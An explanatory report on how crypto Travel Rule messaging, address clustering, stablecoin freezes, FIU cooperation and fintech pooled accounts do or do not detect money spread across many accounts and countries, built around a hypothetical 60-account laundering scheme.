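Many people buy and store crypto through an exchange. Exchanges are one kind of virtual asset service provider (VASP), a business that exchanges, holds or transfers crypto assets for customers. A regulated exchange checks its customers' identities much as a bank does. It usually gives each customer a deposit address, moves the deposits into shared wallets, and pays withdrawals from those wallets. The ledger therefore shows that $1,000 came from the exchange, but only the exchange knows which customer sent it.

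Transfers between two customers of the same exchange usually don't appear on the public ledger, just as most transfers within one bank don't appear in payment system data.

Sometimes an exchange doesn't know whose money it is handling. FATF's latest update on crypto regulation (2026) describes offshore exchanges that open accounts at licensed ones while posing as ordinary retail customers. One apparent customer may then be moving money for many people whom the licensed exchange has never checked.

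### One transfer, step by step

In 2019 FATF extended its Travel Rule from banks to crypto businesses. The rule requires them to include sender and recipient details with a transfer. If Ana, a customer of exchange A, sends $5,000 in crypto to Ben at exchange B, exchange A must give exchange B both people's details.

1. Exchange A has to find out who controls Ben's address. It can ask Ana, look the address up in a commercial database or query other exchanges through a messaging network. It should also check that B is a genuine business that can keep personal data safe.
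2. A sends B the names of Ana and Ben, their account numbers or wallet addresses, and a further detail about Ana, such as her home address or her date and place of birth. This message travels through a private channel and not on the blockchain.
3. B checks that Ben's name matches its own records and screens Ana's name against sanctions lists. It relies on A to have verified Ana's identity.
4. If details are missing or wrong, B can ask A for them, return the money or report a suspicion. B cannot stop a blockchain transfer from arriving, but it can delay crediting the money to Ben.

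FATF lets countries limit the full requirements to transfers above $1,000 or €1,000. Smaller transfers still need names and wallet addresses, but exchanges don't have to verify them unless they suspect a crime. The US threshold is $3,000, while the EU has required full details for transfers of any size between providers since the end of 2024. A $2,000 transfer therefore needs full details in the EU and none in the United States. RUSI's *Getting the Financial Action Task Force’s Travel Rule Right* (2026), which discusses FATF's revised rule for payments generally, points out that where a currency is volatile, the same payment can cross the threshold within days. Swings in crypto prices have the same effect.

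Most exchanges format the data using IVMS101, a standard that industry groups published in 2020. It specifies, for example, how to record a name or a date of birth, so that B's software can read what A's software wrote. Several competing networks carry the formatted data, and an exchange on one cannot always reach an exchange on another.

### Countries that started at different times

The rule works properly only if both exchanges follow it. If B's country has no such law, B may have no system for receiving Ana's details, and A must decide whether to send the money anyway. The industry calls this the sunrise problem, because the rule takes effect at different times in different places. Under British guidance, an exchange in A's position should collect and store the information even if B cannot receive it.

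The table shows how many jurisdictions told FATF that they had passed Travel Rule legislation. The last column, calculated from those answers, gives the chance that two jurisdictions picked at random both had the law.

| Survey | Jurisdictions with legislation | Share | Chance that both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 of 90 | 39% | 15% |
| 2024 | 65 of 94 | 69% | 48% |
| 2025 | 85 of 117 | 73% | 53% |
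| 2026 | 91 of 109 | 83% | 70% |

Another 11 jurisdictions were introducing the law in 2026. Part of the latest rise is due to fewer respondents, since 91 out of the previous year's 117 would be 78%. The last column doesn't measure the share of transfers that the rule covers, because crypto trading is concentrated in certain countries.

Enforcement is much further behind than legislation. Of the 91 jurisdictions with Travel Rule legislation, 55 had not yet issued findings or taken action against an exchange over the rule. FATF thinks this is probably because many of the laws are recent. Only 36 jurisdictions enforce the rule, so the chance that two picked at random both enforce it is about 11%.

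These are the jurisdictions' own reports. Outside assessors have judged crypto regulation as a whole more harshly, rating only 51 of 149 jurisdictions "largely compliant" with FATF's crypto standards as of April 2026, according to CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026). The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that FATF's members agreed in October to a new targeted review and faster follow-up.

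### The 60 accounts at 20 exchanges

Under the Travel Rule, one exchange sends data to another for each transfer, and nobody collects all the messages. The rule would therefore not create a pool of data even if every country enforced it.

Suppose the 60 accounts in the earlier example are at 20 exchanges, three at each, and each account receives $1,000 a week in crypto from customers of other exchanges. Under the EU's rules, this would produce 480 messages over the eight weeks, 24 of them to each of the 20 exchanges. Each exchange would learn who was paying its three customers, which a bank often cannot establish, but it would not see the other 456 messages. Under the American threshold, the rule would not require any messages. If the payers instead sent dollars by bank transfer and the account holders used the money to buy crypto, the crypto rule would not apply to those deposits.

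The rule helps more if all 60 accounts send their $8,000 to one collector at a twenty-first exchange. That exchange would receive 60 messages with names and other details, and might notice that several senders live at the same address. In the layered version, though, six exchanges would each receive details of ten senders, and the seventh would receive only the details of the six intermediaries, because Travel Rule messages don't include where the sender got the money.

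The public ledger can't easily fill this gap, because each exchange mixes its customers' money in shared wallets. An analyst could see $80,000 arrive at an exchange and $80,000 leave an hour later, but a busy exchange might make many similar payments in that hour.

The ledger is much more useful if the operator withdraws everything to a single address outside the exchanges. Anyone could then see $480,000 arriving there from 20 exchanges, without any exchange sharing data. Investigators could ask those exchanges which customers made the withdrawals, going through foreign FIUs where necessary. A careful operator would instead withdraw to 60 separate addresses.

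Criminals do spread money across exchange accounts. In June 2025, Spanish police broke up an investment fraud network that had allegedly laundered about €460 million from over 5,000 victims. According to FATF, the network collected money in cash, by bank transfer and in crypto, and moved it through payment companies and exchange accounts in different names.

### Working out which addresses belong together

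Analytics firms try to group addresses that the same person or business controls, a technique called address clustering. The best-known method groups addresses that fund the same Bitcoin payment, because whoever makes the payment normally needs the secret key to each one. If the operator left $8,000 in each of 60 addresses and then bought a $480,000 house with a single payment from all of them, clustering software would put the 60 addresses in one group.

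Another method traces the change from a payment. If someone spends $3,000 from a Bitcoin address holding $8,000, the remaining $5,000 often goes to a new address the same person controls. The software has to infer which of the two receiving addresses belongs to the sender, and a mistake adds a stranger's address to the group. Some users also deliberately combine their payments so that the first method groups unrelated people.

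On Ethereum and Tron, an ordinary transfer comes from only one address, so analysts need other clues to link addresses. For example, a new address needs a small amount of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and if one wallet supplied it to all 60 addresses, the same person may control them. FATF reports that criminals can now use services that obscure this pattern.

Once an analytics firm identifies one address, perhaps from a court record or a test payment to an exchange, it can apply the name to the whole group, which also spreads any mistake. Firms can also reach very different results from the same public ledgers. FATF could not give a definitive estimate of how much crypto people send each other without an exchange because the firms' figures differed so much.

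### Alerts and freezes

Exchanges can also warn each other about suspicious addresses. In August 2025 the analytics company TRM Labs (2025) launched Beacon Network, whose founding members included Coinbase, Binance, Kraken and PayPal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TRM Launches Industry-Wide Platform to Fight Crypto Crimes*, approved investigators flag an address, and the software flags related wallets too. If money from those wallets reaches a member exchange, the software immediately alerts the exchange, which can hold the deposit before the customer withdraws it.

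This comes closer to pooling than the Travel Rule does, because every member benefits from one investigator's discovery. But it still depends on leads, so it would miss the 60 accounts until someone had a reason to flag an address. Extending labels automatically also risks holding up money that belongs to someone who just sold a laptop to a criminal.

Some units can freeze stablecoins without waiting for them to reach an exchange. Stablecoins are crypto tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Tether can block an address from transferring USDT, the stablecoin it issues. In September 2024 Tether, TRON and TRM Labs set up the T3 Financial Crime Unit to trace and freeze criminal USDT on the Tron blockchain.

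| Freezes | Amount | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon Network's early pilots | about $2.3 million frozen or intercepted | TRM Labs |
| T3, September 2024 to May 2026 | over $450 million | T3's members |
| Tether's response to the theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 | over $1.5 billion | Tether |
| All Tether freezes, as of November 2026 | over $7 billion | Tether |

The Beacon figure is the company's own claim, repeated in Particle.news' *TRM Labs Launches Beacon Network for Real-Time Crypto Crime Alerts*. The amounts in the table also overlap. Tether's total includes the Binance money, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026), and probably T3's freezes, since Tether is the company that can block USDT. Tether says about 1.2 billion USDT has gone back to owners and law enforcement, or roughly a sixth of everything it has frozen.

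TRON DAO's *$450 Million Frozen And Counting* says the T3 unit intercepted 43.9% more money in 2025 than in the previous year. But T3 only started in September 2024, so if these are calendar years, the average amount it intercepted per month fell by about half.

The unit shut down in late August 2026 amid slow responses and poor coordination, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Coin Insider's *Tron, Tether and Chainalysis Launch Task Force to Freeze Stolen USDT Faster* (2026). On 12 November, its members Tron and Tether launched a replacement with Chainalysis, a rival of the third member, TRM Labs. The Block's *Tron, Tether and Chainalysis form new alliance to tackle AI-powered crypto crime* (2026) quotes Tether's chief executive as saying it is no longer enough to wait for a victim to report a crime. The launch announcement did not include a target time for freezing money or a date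 for publishing results.

Tether has not always acted on victims' reports. *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable*, by ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, describes a man who lost his retirement savings to fraud and gave Tether the address involved. Tether replied that it was "not in a position to determine the validity of these transfers". Four tracing experts told ICIJ that the address was sending USDT to an address at Huione, a Cambodian financial group, which had also received other victims' money. Tether has good reason not to freeze an address on one stranger's word, but it could have checked the ledger for the same links.

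Criminals can also switch to tokens that nobody will freeze. FATF says a Cambodian financial group that had laundered at least $4 billion launched its own stablecoin after another issuer froze over $29 million in a wallet linked to the group. The group advertised its stablecoin as immune to freezing.

An issuer's freeze can also be too broad to stop dispersed accumulation. If the 60 accounts hold USDT in the exchanges' shared wallets, Tether cannot freeze their balances without freezing other customers' money, so each exchange would have to block its own three accounts.

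### Wallets, swaps and bridges outside the rule

People can also keep crypto in self-held wallets, which they control with their own keys. When two people transfer crypto directly between such wallets, no business is there to check their identities, send Travel Rule data or report a suspicion. The transfer still appears on the ledger. In FATF's survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated these transfers called them high risk, but only 31 of 133 collected data on how common they are.

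Regulators can reach a self-held wallet only when money moves between it and an exchange. In the EU, if the transfer exceeds €1,000, the exchange must check whether its own customer controls the wallet. This check would help identify the operator's wallet if the operator withdrew money to it in their own name, but not if 60 mules each withdrew money to their own wallet and then passed it on.

A decentralised exchange lets people swap one token for another using software on a blockchain, often without any company holding their money or checking who they are. FATF's standards apply if someone controls the service, but regulators have trouble finding that person. Of 142 jurisdictions, 132 had not identified any decentralised finance service in their territory that qualified as a VASP, and only two had licensed or registered one.

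Bridges move value between blockchains. Typically, a user locks up tokens on one blockchain and receives equivalent tokens on another. An analyst can often match the two sides by amount and time, but each crossing adds a chance of error. If each match were 90% reliable, an analyst following money across five bridges would have a 59% chance of getting all five matches right. FATF warns that criminals can use AI to design such routes automatically.

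### Is the Travel Rule worth the loss of privacy?

Critics object that the Travel Rule makes exchanges pass on personal details of people nobody suspects. The privacy risk is greater than with a bank transfer because the ledger is public and permanent. Anyone who learns that a wallet belongs to Ana can look up her balance and her past and future transfers, and thieves who steal the data could use it to choose rich victims. TRON DAO says T3 has already worked on cases of kidnapping and home invasion. The Block reports that a breach at the crypto infrastructure company Chainstack exposed customers' names and email addresses in October 2026.

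Defenders of the rule reply that banks have long sent names with transfers and that crypto users should not be exempt. They add that the exchanges don't publish the data and that both customers have already given their details to an exchange. This argument is good for transfers between two exchanges, because the ledger shows the exchanges' shared wallets and reveals little about a customer's other payments. It is much weaker for self-held wallets, where connecting a name to an address can expose years of transactions.

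A higher threshold would protect more people who make small transfers, but it would also exempt the $1,000 payments in the 60-account example. Exempting them would only slightly weaken detection of dispersed accumulation, because nobody pools the messages about those payments.

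## Sharing financial intelligence across borders

Suppose the 60 accounts in the earlier example are spread over the Netherlands, Spain, the United States and Singapore, with 15 accounts at five institutions in each country. Every account sends its $8,000 to the same collector at another bank in Singapore. Banks report suspicions to the FIU in their own country, so no FIU receives reports from all the banks involved unless the FIUs share them.

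Many FIUs do this through the Egmont Group, a network that 13 of them founded in Brussels in 1995. It had 182 members by July 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024–2025*. A more recent article, Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*, puts the number at 186.

### One request, from the Netherlands to Singapore

Suppose a Dutch bank reports its three accounts because they all pay the same account abroad. The Dutch FIU asks the other four Dutch banks about that foreign account and finds 12 more customers paying it. The FIU now has the collector's name and account number and knows about 15 accounts and $120,000, but not about the other $360,000.

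The next steps follow the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), which are binding on members:

1. The Dutch FIU writes to Singapore's FIU over the Egmont Secure Web, the group's protected network. It describes the case, its link to Singapore, the reason for the request and, as far as possible, how it will use the answer.
2. Singapore's FIU acknowledges the request and makes the same enquiries that it would make for a case of its own. The collector's bank has records of all 60 payers, so Singapore's FIU can now see the entire $480,000.
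3. It replies, and specifies who may see the information and what they may use it for.
4. It can also write to the Spanish and American FIUs about the 15 payers in each of their countries, although neither has asked. The Egmont Group calls this a spontaneous disclosure, and it requires no reply.

Singapore's FIU learns the most because the money converges there. Spain and the United States may learn about the scheme only if Singapore's FIU decides to tell them.

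The Dutch FIU needs Singapore's consent to pass the answer to anyone else, including Spain, or to use it for a new purpose, such as a prosecution. But if its request named the Dutch police as a recipient, it may assume consent unless Singapore explicitly refuses. Singapore should refuse only on limited grounds, for instance if sharing the information could harm a criminal investigation.

Even with consent, prosecutors may need to ask for the bank records again through a treaty on mutual legal assistance, the formal route for getting evidence from abroad. FATF, Egmont Group, INTERPOL and UNODC's *International Co-operation on Money Laundering Detection, Investigation, and Prosecution Handbook* (2025) describes this route as often slower and procedurally complex. (UNODC is the United Nations office on drugs and crime.)

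The Egmont Group encourages FIUs to send at least an interim, partial or negative response within 30 business days (about six weeks). This is a target, not a measure of actual response times. An FIU could meet it with an interim response and still take months to provide the full answer.

A six-week wait would take up most of an eight-week scheme. If the collector had already sent the money to a fifth country, the Dutch FIU would need to make another request there, and two consecutive requests at that pace would take 12 weeks. The Dutch FIU can mark a request as urgent if it gives good reasons, and the other FIU should then try to meet its deadline.

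### Why requests suit known suspects

To request information from another country, an FIU has to know whom it is asking about and why that country is involved. The Egmont Group requires that requests be specific and limited to what is necessary. *Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (2025), a practical guide by the Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC, tells FIUs to avoid "fishing expeditions".

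An FIU that sends a request to several others at once must explain how the case is linked to each country. The Dutch FIU therefore could not ask every other Egmont Group member whether its banks have customers who pay the collector. FinCEN can ask nearly 14,000 American institutions about a suspect under section 314(a), but no FIU can do the equivalent across the Egmont Group.

There are good reasons to restrict broad queries. If all 182 members could send them to each other, small FIUs would spend their time answering them. A government could also use a vague request to find out where its critics keep their money. An FIU can refuse to share information with another FIU that cannot protect it, but may not know how well a distant FIU protects its files.

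As with section 314(a), however, requests do little to uncover networks that nobody has noticed. If the operator left the money in the 60 accounts, nothing about the 15 accounts in the Netherlands would point to those in Spain, Singapore or the United States.

### How much the FIUs exchange

The table compares the Egmont Group's totals for 2024 with FinCEN's figures for fiscal 2025. The last row is calculated from the others.

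| | Egmont Group members, 2024 | United States, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 22,625 | 539 |
| Requests received | not given | 1,131 |
| Spontaneous disclosures sent | 106,736 | 359 |
| Spontaneous disclosures received | not given | 888 |
| Suspicious activity reports from firms | 22.6 million | 4.8 million |
| Reports from firms per request sent | about 1,000 | about 8,900 |

Requests abroad are rare compared with the number of reports firms file. Many reports have no foreign link, so a low rate is partly to be expected. One request can also cover more than 50 people or companies, so a single request from Singapore could in principle list all 45 foreign accounts in the example.

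Spontaneous disclosures outnumber requests by almost five to one across the Egmont Group. They matter more for detecting funds accumulated across many institutions, because they can alert a country that had no reason to ask. But the count of spontaneous disclosures includes those made to foreign authorities other than financial intelligence units (FIUs), and it does not show how many were useful. The Egmont Group also warns that its totals change with the number of FIUs that answer its annual survey.

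FinCEN sends fewer disclosures than requests, the reverse of the wider pattern, and receives about twice as many requests as it sends. In fiscal 2025 it sent 1,115 responses to foreign requests, which roughly kept up with the number it received. Of the 37 prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's awards that year, five had used the Egmont channel and 14 had used section 314(a).

The guide for FIUs lists some mundane obstacles: differences in language and time zone, staff shortages, and national laws that require a formal agreement before two FIUs can exchange anything. Members of the Egmont Group signed 47 such agreements at its 2025 meeting. The group also reviewed two formal complaints and found that the FIUs involved had breached some of its requirements. It gives few details of the breaches, and the low number of complaints among 182 members may reflect a reluctance to complain as much as good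 behaviour.

### Matching coded records

FIUs in the EU can also discover that they are interested in the same person through FIU.net, their own secure network for exchanging information. It can compare coded records, much as the Dutch banks' utility did. The codes stand for identifying details such as names and dates of birth. If the same code appears in two countries' files, the FIUs may hold information on the same person, and one can send the other an ordinary request.

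In the example, suppose a Spanish bank had separately reported its customers for paying the collector. The Dutch and Spanish files would both contain the collector's details, and a match could connect two investigations that neither FIU knew were related. The 30 Dutch and Spanish account holders would produce no matches, because they are 30 different people. Matching also can't find anyone who isn't already in an FIU's files, a limitation it shares with Data Fusion in Britain.

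The American and Singaporean FIUs are outside the EU's network. The Egmont Group is developing a matching system for the Egmont Secure Web, which could eventually make matching available to all its members. That would be a considerable improvement on asking one country at a time. The group's next strategic plan could also require members to exchange information more systematically, according to Money Laundering Bulletin.

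### What joint analysis adds

In a joint analysis, two or more FIUs examine a case together and share their data, methods and tools. When an FIU sends a request instead, it has to think of the question first, because the other FIU answers what it has been asked. By comparing their payment records in a joint analysis, the Dutch and Spanish FIUs could notice, for example, that all 30 accounts receive money on the same day each week, even if neither had thought to ask about it.

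Joint analysis is not yet widely used and can raise significant legal and operational difficulties, according to the FATF, Egmont Group, INTERPOL and UNODC handbook, which draws on answers from 106 jurisdictions.

The EU is trying to make it routine for financial intelligence units (FIUs) in different countries to analyse cases together. *Article 32 Joint analyses* (2024), part of its latest anti-money laundering directive, requires member states to ensure that their FIUs can do this. When a case needs difficult analysis and has links to other member states, FIUs can set up a joint team for a specific purpose and a limited time, with help from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA).

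AMLA was still building the system in 2026:

- **Staff:** the first six delegates from national FIUs had joined by the end of 2025, and work on a method for joint analyses was under way (AMLA (2026)).
- **Network:** AMLA is taking over the hosting of FIU.net, as Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026) explains. Improvements will continue through 2027, according to eucrim's *AMLA Publishes First Single Programming Document for 2026–2028*.
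- **Common forms:** in July 2026, AMLA (2026) finalised templates for every kind of exchange between FIUs and simpler rules on consent. The European Commission still had to adopt them, and they take effect in stages in July 2027 and July 2028 (Plenitude Consulting's *AMLA Finalises FIU Cooperation and EPPO Reporting Standards* (2026)).
- **First case:** AMLA planned to coordinate its first joint analysis by the end of 2026, AMLP Forum reports.

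Simpler consent rules could help as much as the joint teams do. If the Dutch FIU could pass on what it learned from Spain without asking for consent each time, every stage of an investigation would take less time.

Joint analysis still begins with transactions that someone has reported as suspicious. In BIS's cross-border simulation, the gains from wider data came from searching everyone's payments, which these teams do not do.

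### What a bank may tell a foreign bank

Banks can sometimes warn each other across borders without going through an FIU. FinCEN's guidance *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (September 2025) encourages American institutions to share information with appropriate foreign ones, including their own foreign affiliates and the foreign banks for which they process payments. It confirms that the Bank Secrecy Act generally allows such sharing, provided that nobody reveals whether a SAR exists.

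The permitted material is much like what American banks may share with each other under section 314(b). An American bank in the example could send the collector's bank in Singapore its customers' names, the dates and amounts of their payments, and even the alert its software raised. It would have to remove an analyst's opinion that the payments were suspicious, because the opinion could reveal the bank's decision about a SAR.

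But even if one law permits the sharing, a customer could still sue the bank under another. FinCEN's guidance covers sharing outside the section 314(b) safe harbour, and does not address other American privacy laws or any foreign law.

The fact sheet FinCEN published in June 2026 did little to close this gap. As Clyde & Co explain, an American bank may pass on what it learned under section 314(b) to a foreign affiliate, but only for purposes the rules allow. The safe harbour covers that disclosure only if the recipient also counts as a financial institution under the American rules, which most banks with no American operations probably don't.

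The recipient must also follow its own country's laws. Bank secrecy may prevent the Singapore bank from replying about its customer, and EU data protection law restricts sending personal data outside the EU. Article 75 will give European banks a clearer basis for some sharing from 2027. Clyde & Co note that Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act applies to everyone within the UK's jurisdiction, and that some countries allow disclosures about suspicious activity reports that American law forbids. A bank that operates in several countries has to comply with each country's laws.

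Under the Egmont Group's principles, an FIU should not refuse another FIU's request just because its country's banks owe their customers secrecy. The Singapore bank might be unable to answer a Dutch bank's question, but Singapore's FIU could get the same information and send it to the Dutch FIU. Going through the FIUs is slower but may be the only way to get an answer.

### Freezing stolen money abroad

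FIUs can move much faster when they know exactly what they are looking for. Through its Rapid Response Program, FinCEN works with law enforcement and foreign FIUs to recover money stolen through online fraud.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Share of amount reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the programme | $362.6 million | 100% |
| Frozen by foreign partners | $182.2 million | 50% |
| Returned to victims | $95.5 million | 26% |

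Since 2015, the programme's partners have frozen more than $1.76 billion and returned $991 million. Money had gone to 96 foreign jurisdictions, so the programme does not depend on a few close allies.

Freezing half the money is impressive, given how quickly criminals can move it on. It shows that some FIUs can act much faster than the six weeks an ordinary request might take, although the figures do not include the time from report to freeze. The 50% also covers only cases that reached the programme. Victims who notice the fraud late may never reach it, so the share frozen of all stolen money sent abroad is probably much lower.

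The response also depends on the law in the receiving country. Of 139 FIUs that answered the Egmont Group's survey, 97 could suspend a transaction and 58 could freeze funds or other assets. An FIU without the necessary power would have to find another authority to act, which takes time.

About half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and persuades a company to pay the wrong account. The company's bank has a record of the amount, date and receiving account, so FinCEN can tell one foreign FIU which account to look at. The victim's complaint gives that FIU grounds to act. The programme handled 815 transactions in fiscal 2025, with an average value of about $445,000, nearly as much as the entire $480,000 scheme in the example.

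Investigators have none of these starting points when a network is unknown. If the 60 accounts hold drug money, no victim will complain, and each payment is too small to justify an urgent request. The operator could empty all 60 in an afternoon, but before anyone could ask for a freeze, an analyst would have to discover that the accounts belonged together, work out which countries they were in and gather enough evidence to satisfy the authorities in each.

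## Payment routes outside the partnerships

The 60 accounts in the earlier example were at banks or crypto exchanges. People also hold and move money through payment apps, prepaid cards, online shops and informal networks, and few of the businesses behind them take part in the sharing schemes. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* warns that criminals may spread their transactions across several money services businesses (MSBs), such as money transmitters and cheque cashers. This makes the money harder for investigators to follow.

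### Who has to report and who shares

How much investigators can learn about a payment route depends largely on whether its operator must report suspicions and whether it shares information with other firms. The table gives rough answers for the United States, though many depend on how a particular company is set up.

| Route | Must the operator report suspicions? | Does it share with other firms? |
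|---|---|---|
| Money transmitters | Yes | A few hundred have registered under section 314(b) |
| E-money and reloadable prepaid cards | Usually, as MSBs | As for money transmitters |
| Gift cards for a single shop | Usually not | Rarely |
| Online marketplaces | Usually not, though a payments subsidiary may have to | Rarely |
| Gambling | Casinos must; rules for other gambling are uneven | Some casinos have registered |
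| Credits in video games | Usually not | Rarely |
| Freelance and payroll platforms | Only if the platform counts as a financial institution | Only if it qualifies |
| Fintechs with a partner bank | The bank must, and the fintech may have to | The bank can; the fintech only if it qualifies |
| Informal value transfer | Yes, but many operators never register | Hardly ever |

Even among firms with a duty to report, few share information. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* lists over 7,000 section 314(b) participants at the end of 2020, including 4,279 banks and credit unions, 1,684 securities and futures firms, 486 MSBs and 285 casinos. The total had changed little by fiscal 2025, when FinCEN counted over 7,200.

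According to the U.S. Treasury, 29,514 money services businesses (MSBs) were registered with FinCEN in December 2025. Even if as many took part as in 2020, they would make up only about 1.6% of registered MSBs. Many of the rest are probably small shops, and a few large transmitters may handle most of the money, so participants could see much more than 1.6% of payments. FinCEN does not publish that share.

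The UK taskforce now includes payment, telecoms and crypto companies, though the National Crime Agency doesn't say how many of each. These firms can help with a known suspect, but Data Fusion's search for unknown networks still relies on customer data from eight banks.

### One pooled account, thousands of customers

A fintech is a technology company that offers financial services, often without a banking licence. Suppose one runs a payment app with 50,000 customers and keeps all their money in a single account at a partner bank. The fintech's ledger lists each customer's balance, such as $300 for Ana and $8,000 for Ben, but the bank's may show only one account containing $40 million.

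If Ana pays Ben, the fintech changes two numbers in its ledger and the bank doesn't see the payment. If all 60 accounts in the example were on this app and paid a collector who also used it, neither the bank nor any payment system would have a record of those payments. The bank would see $480,000 leave only when the collector withdrew it, from an account that might pay out millions every day.

Pooled accounts also make network analysis harder. In a graph of bank payments, the app's 50,000 customers appear as one node that receives money from thousands of people and sends money to thousands of others. An analyst who traces stolen money into that node can't match outgoing payments to incoming ones without asking the fintech.

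Some partner banks avoid this problem by getting a copy of the fintech's ledger or giving each customer a separate account number. A bank that does this for several fintechs could see more than an ordinary bank. If 20 fintechs each held three of the 60 accounts and all used the same partner bank, that bank could see the whole scheme.

American regulators say that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibilities. But the U.S. Treasury warns that layers of companies can make it unclear who is responsible for monitoring, and that a fintech can grow too fast for its compliance staff to keep up.

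The Treasury also describes Silvergate Bank, which ran an internal network on which its crypto business customers could pay each other dollars almost instantly. The Federal Reserve found deficiencies in how Silvergate monitored these payments and fined it $43 million. Other banks could not have made up for the weak monitoring, because the payments never left Silvergate's own ledger.

### Moving value without a matching bank transfer

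Informal value transfer systems, such as hawala, operate outside the formal financial system. They take money in one place and make the same value available to someone in another. They can be legal, and many people use them to send money to their families.

Some Chinese money laundering networks use the same method for Mexican drug cartels, as FinCEN (2025) explains in an advisory to banks. Suppose a cartel has $100,000 in cash in Los Angeles and wants pesos in Mexico. A family in China wants $100,000 in California, but Chinese rules let each citizen exchange only about $50,000 a year.

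1. The network's members in Los Angeles take the cartel's cash.
2. Their partners in Mexico pay the cartel the same value in pesos, minus a small fee.
3. The family pays the same value in yuan, plus a much larger fee, into a Chinese account that the network controls.
4. The network gives the family the dollars in the United States, usually after putting the cash through American bank accounts.
5. The network sells the yuan for pesos to importers in Mexico who do business in China, which replaces the pesos it paid the cartel.

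US investigators call these matching payments mirror transactions. The network can charge the cartel a low fee because it makes most of its money from the Chinese buyers. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Issues Advisory Highlighting Nexus Between Chinese Money Laundering Networks and Mexico-Based* quotes a US indictment that puts the fee at 0.5 to 2%, compared with 5 to 10% or more for older methods.

No bank transfer crosses a border in this example. The Mexican authorities could see a payment in pesos and the Chinese authorities could see one in yuan, but no payment record connects the two. Even a pool of every bank's payments in all three countries, like the cross-border pool in Project Aurora, would lack that link. The networks can also use crypto instead of the peso payment, and no regulated firm handles crypto that moves between self-held wallets.

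The scheme is easiest to detect where the cash enters American accounts. The networks need many accounts for this and often use money mules, including Chinese students who lend out their accounts for a fee. The problem is again that the money is spread across many institutions.

### What five years of reports showed

FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, published in August 2025, analyses 137,153 reports that 1,038 institutions filed from 2020 to 2024. The reports covered about $312 billion in suspicious activity.

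| Who filed | Institutions | Reports | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and credit unions | 489 | 117,380 | about $246 billion |
| MSBs | 222 | 12,321 | over $42 billion |
| Casinos, securities firms, insurers, lenders and others | 327 | 7,452 | about $24 billion |

Banks and credit unions filed most of the reports, but this doesn't prove that most of the laundering went through them. They may be better at noticing and reporting it. The 222 money services businesses that filed are less than 1% of those now registered. Only three filers fell into the "other" category, which includes online retailers.

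In one case, 12 institutions filed 34 reports on the same person between 2015 and 2024, covering over $81 million. About half of the reports described the person as a student, at four different colleges. No single institution had all 34 reports, but FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, did because every institution reports to it. A financial intelligence unit can therefore piece together a case spread across many firms even if they never share information with each other, as long as each firm finds its own part suspicious.

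In another case, a single filer identified a suspected network of American electronics companies and thousands of Chinese nationals, who made over seven million credit card charges for electronics and gift cards between 2019 and 2024. The charges totalled more than $6 billion, or about $860 each. The companies reimbursed the buyers and paid them a fee. In schemes of this kind, launderers often move value out of the country by exporting goods such as phones for resale instead of sending money.

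Online marketplaces could help expose such schemes. FinCEN tells banks to look out for a business that regularly receives money from online marketplaces but rarely appears to buy any stock. The bank can see that the account shows few stock purchases, and the marketplace knows what the business is selling and how much of it, but either might dismiss its half of the evidence.

The $312 billion is not an estimate of the money laundered. FinCEN notes that reports can include attempted payments, transfers between accounts and legal activity, and that later reports may repeat earlier amounts. The average report covered about $2.3 million but the median was about $86,000, so a small number of very large reports account for much of the total. FinCEN also used keywords to select reports on people with Chinese passports, so the figures can't be used to compare these networks with other launderers.

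According to FinCEN's *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions and Law Enforcement*, banks have filed over 500 further reports that cite the August advisory, covering about $7.1 billion in transactions between December 2018 and November 2025.

### Does money move when one route tightens?

Displacement is the movement of illicit money to less closely watched routes when controls on other routes tighten. FinCEN thinks it helped the Chinese networks grow. In 2010 Mexico capped most individuals' US cash deposits at $4,000 a month. This made it harder for cartels to use Mexican banks and led them to look for launderers in the United States.

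For a long time there was little evidence beyond such accounts. In their 2006 review, *Money Laundering*, Levi and Reuter concluded that the effects of controls on laundering methods were known only from anecdotes.

The most direct measurement since then comes from *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations* (Colella, Maskus and Peri, 2024), which examines what happened in the United States after a group of Caribbean tax havens tightened their rules, mostly in 2009. It uses leaked records such as the Panama Papers to identify which US counties already had financial links to those havens, then compares growth in the number of local businesses in counties with more and fewer links.

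RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, a summary of the latest version, reports that offshore links fell by 3% and the number of businesses rose by about 0.6% in the more exposed counties. Across the country, this would amount to about 47,000 extra businesses worth $14 billion, or roughly $300,000 each. The researchers believe many were front companies, which mix dirty money with the takings of a real business. The new businesses had few workers and unusually high revenue per worker, and the effect was strongest in areas with a lot of drug trafficking.

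This evidence of displacement is good but indirect, as the researchers acknowledge, because they could not identify any particular business as a front. The rules also tightened during a recession, and counties with offshore links, many of them financial centres, may have recovered differently from the rest. The results held when the researchers added various controls, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

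The number of small businesses can also rise after a crackdown for reasons other than laundering. *The Weight of Compliance* (Agca, Slutzky and Zeume) found that when US authorities enforced money laundering rules more strictly, small banks shrank and large banks grew in the counties most exposed to laundering. Small businesses in those counties then grew as lending changed.

*Drug Money and Bank Lending*, a study of Colombia, found that bank deposits grew more slowly in areas with more drug activity after the country tightened its rules. The slowdown appeared about 18 months later, when enforcement became stricter. This suggests that drug money left the banks or stayed out of them, but it doesn't show where the money went instead.

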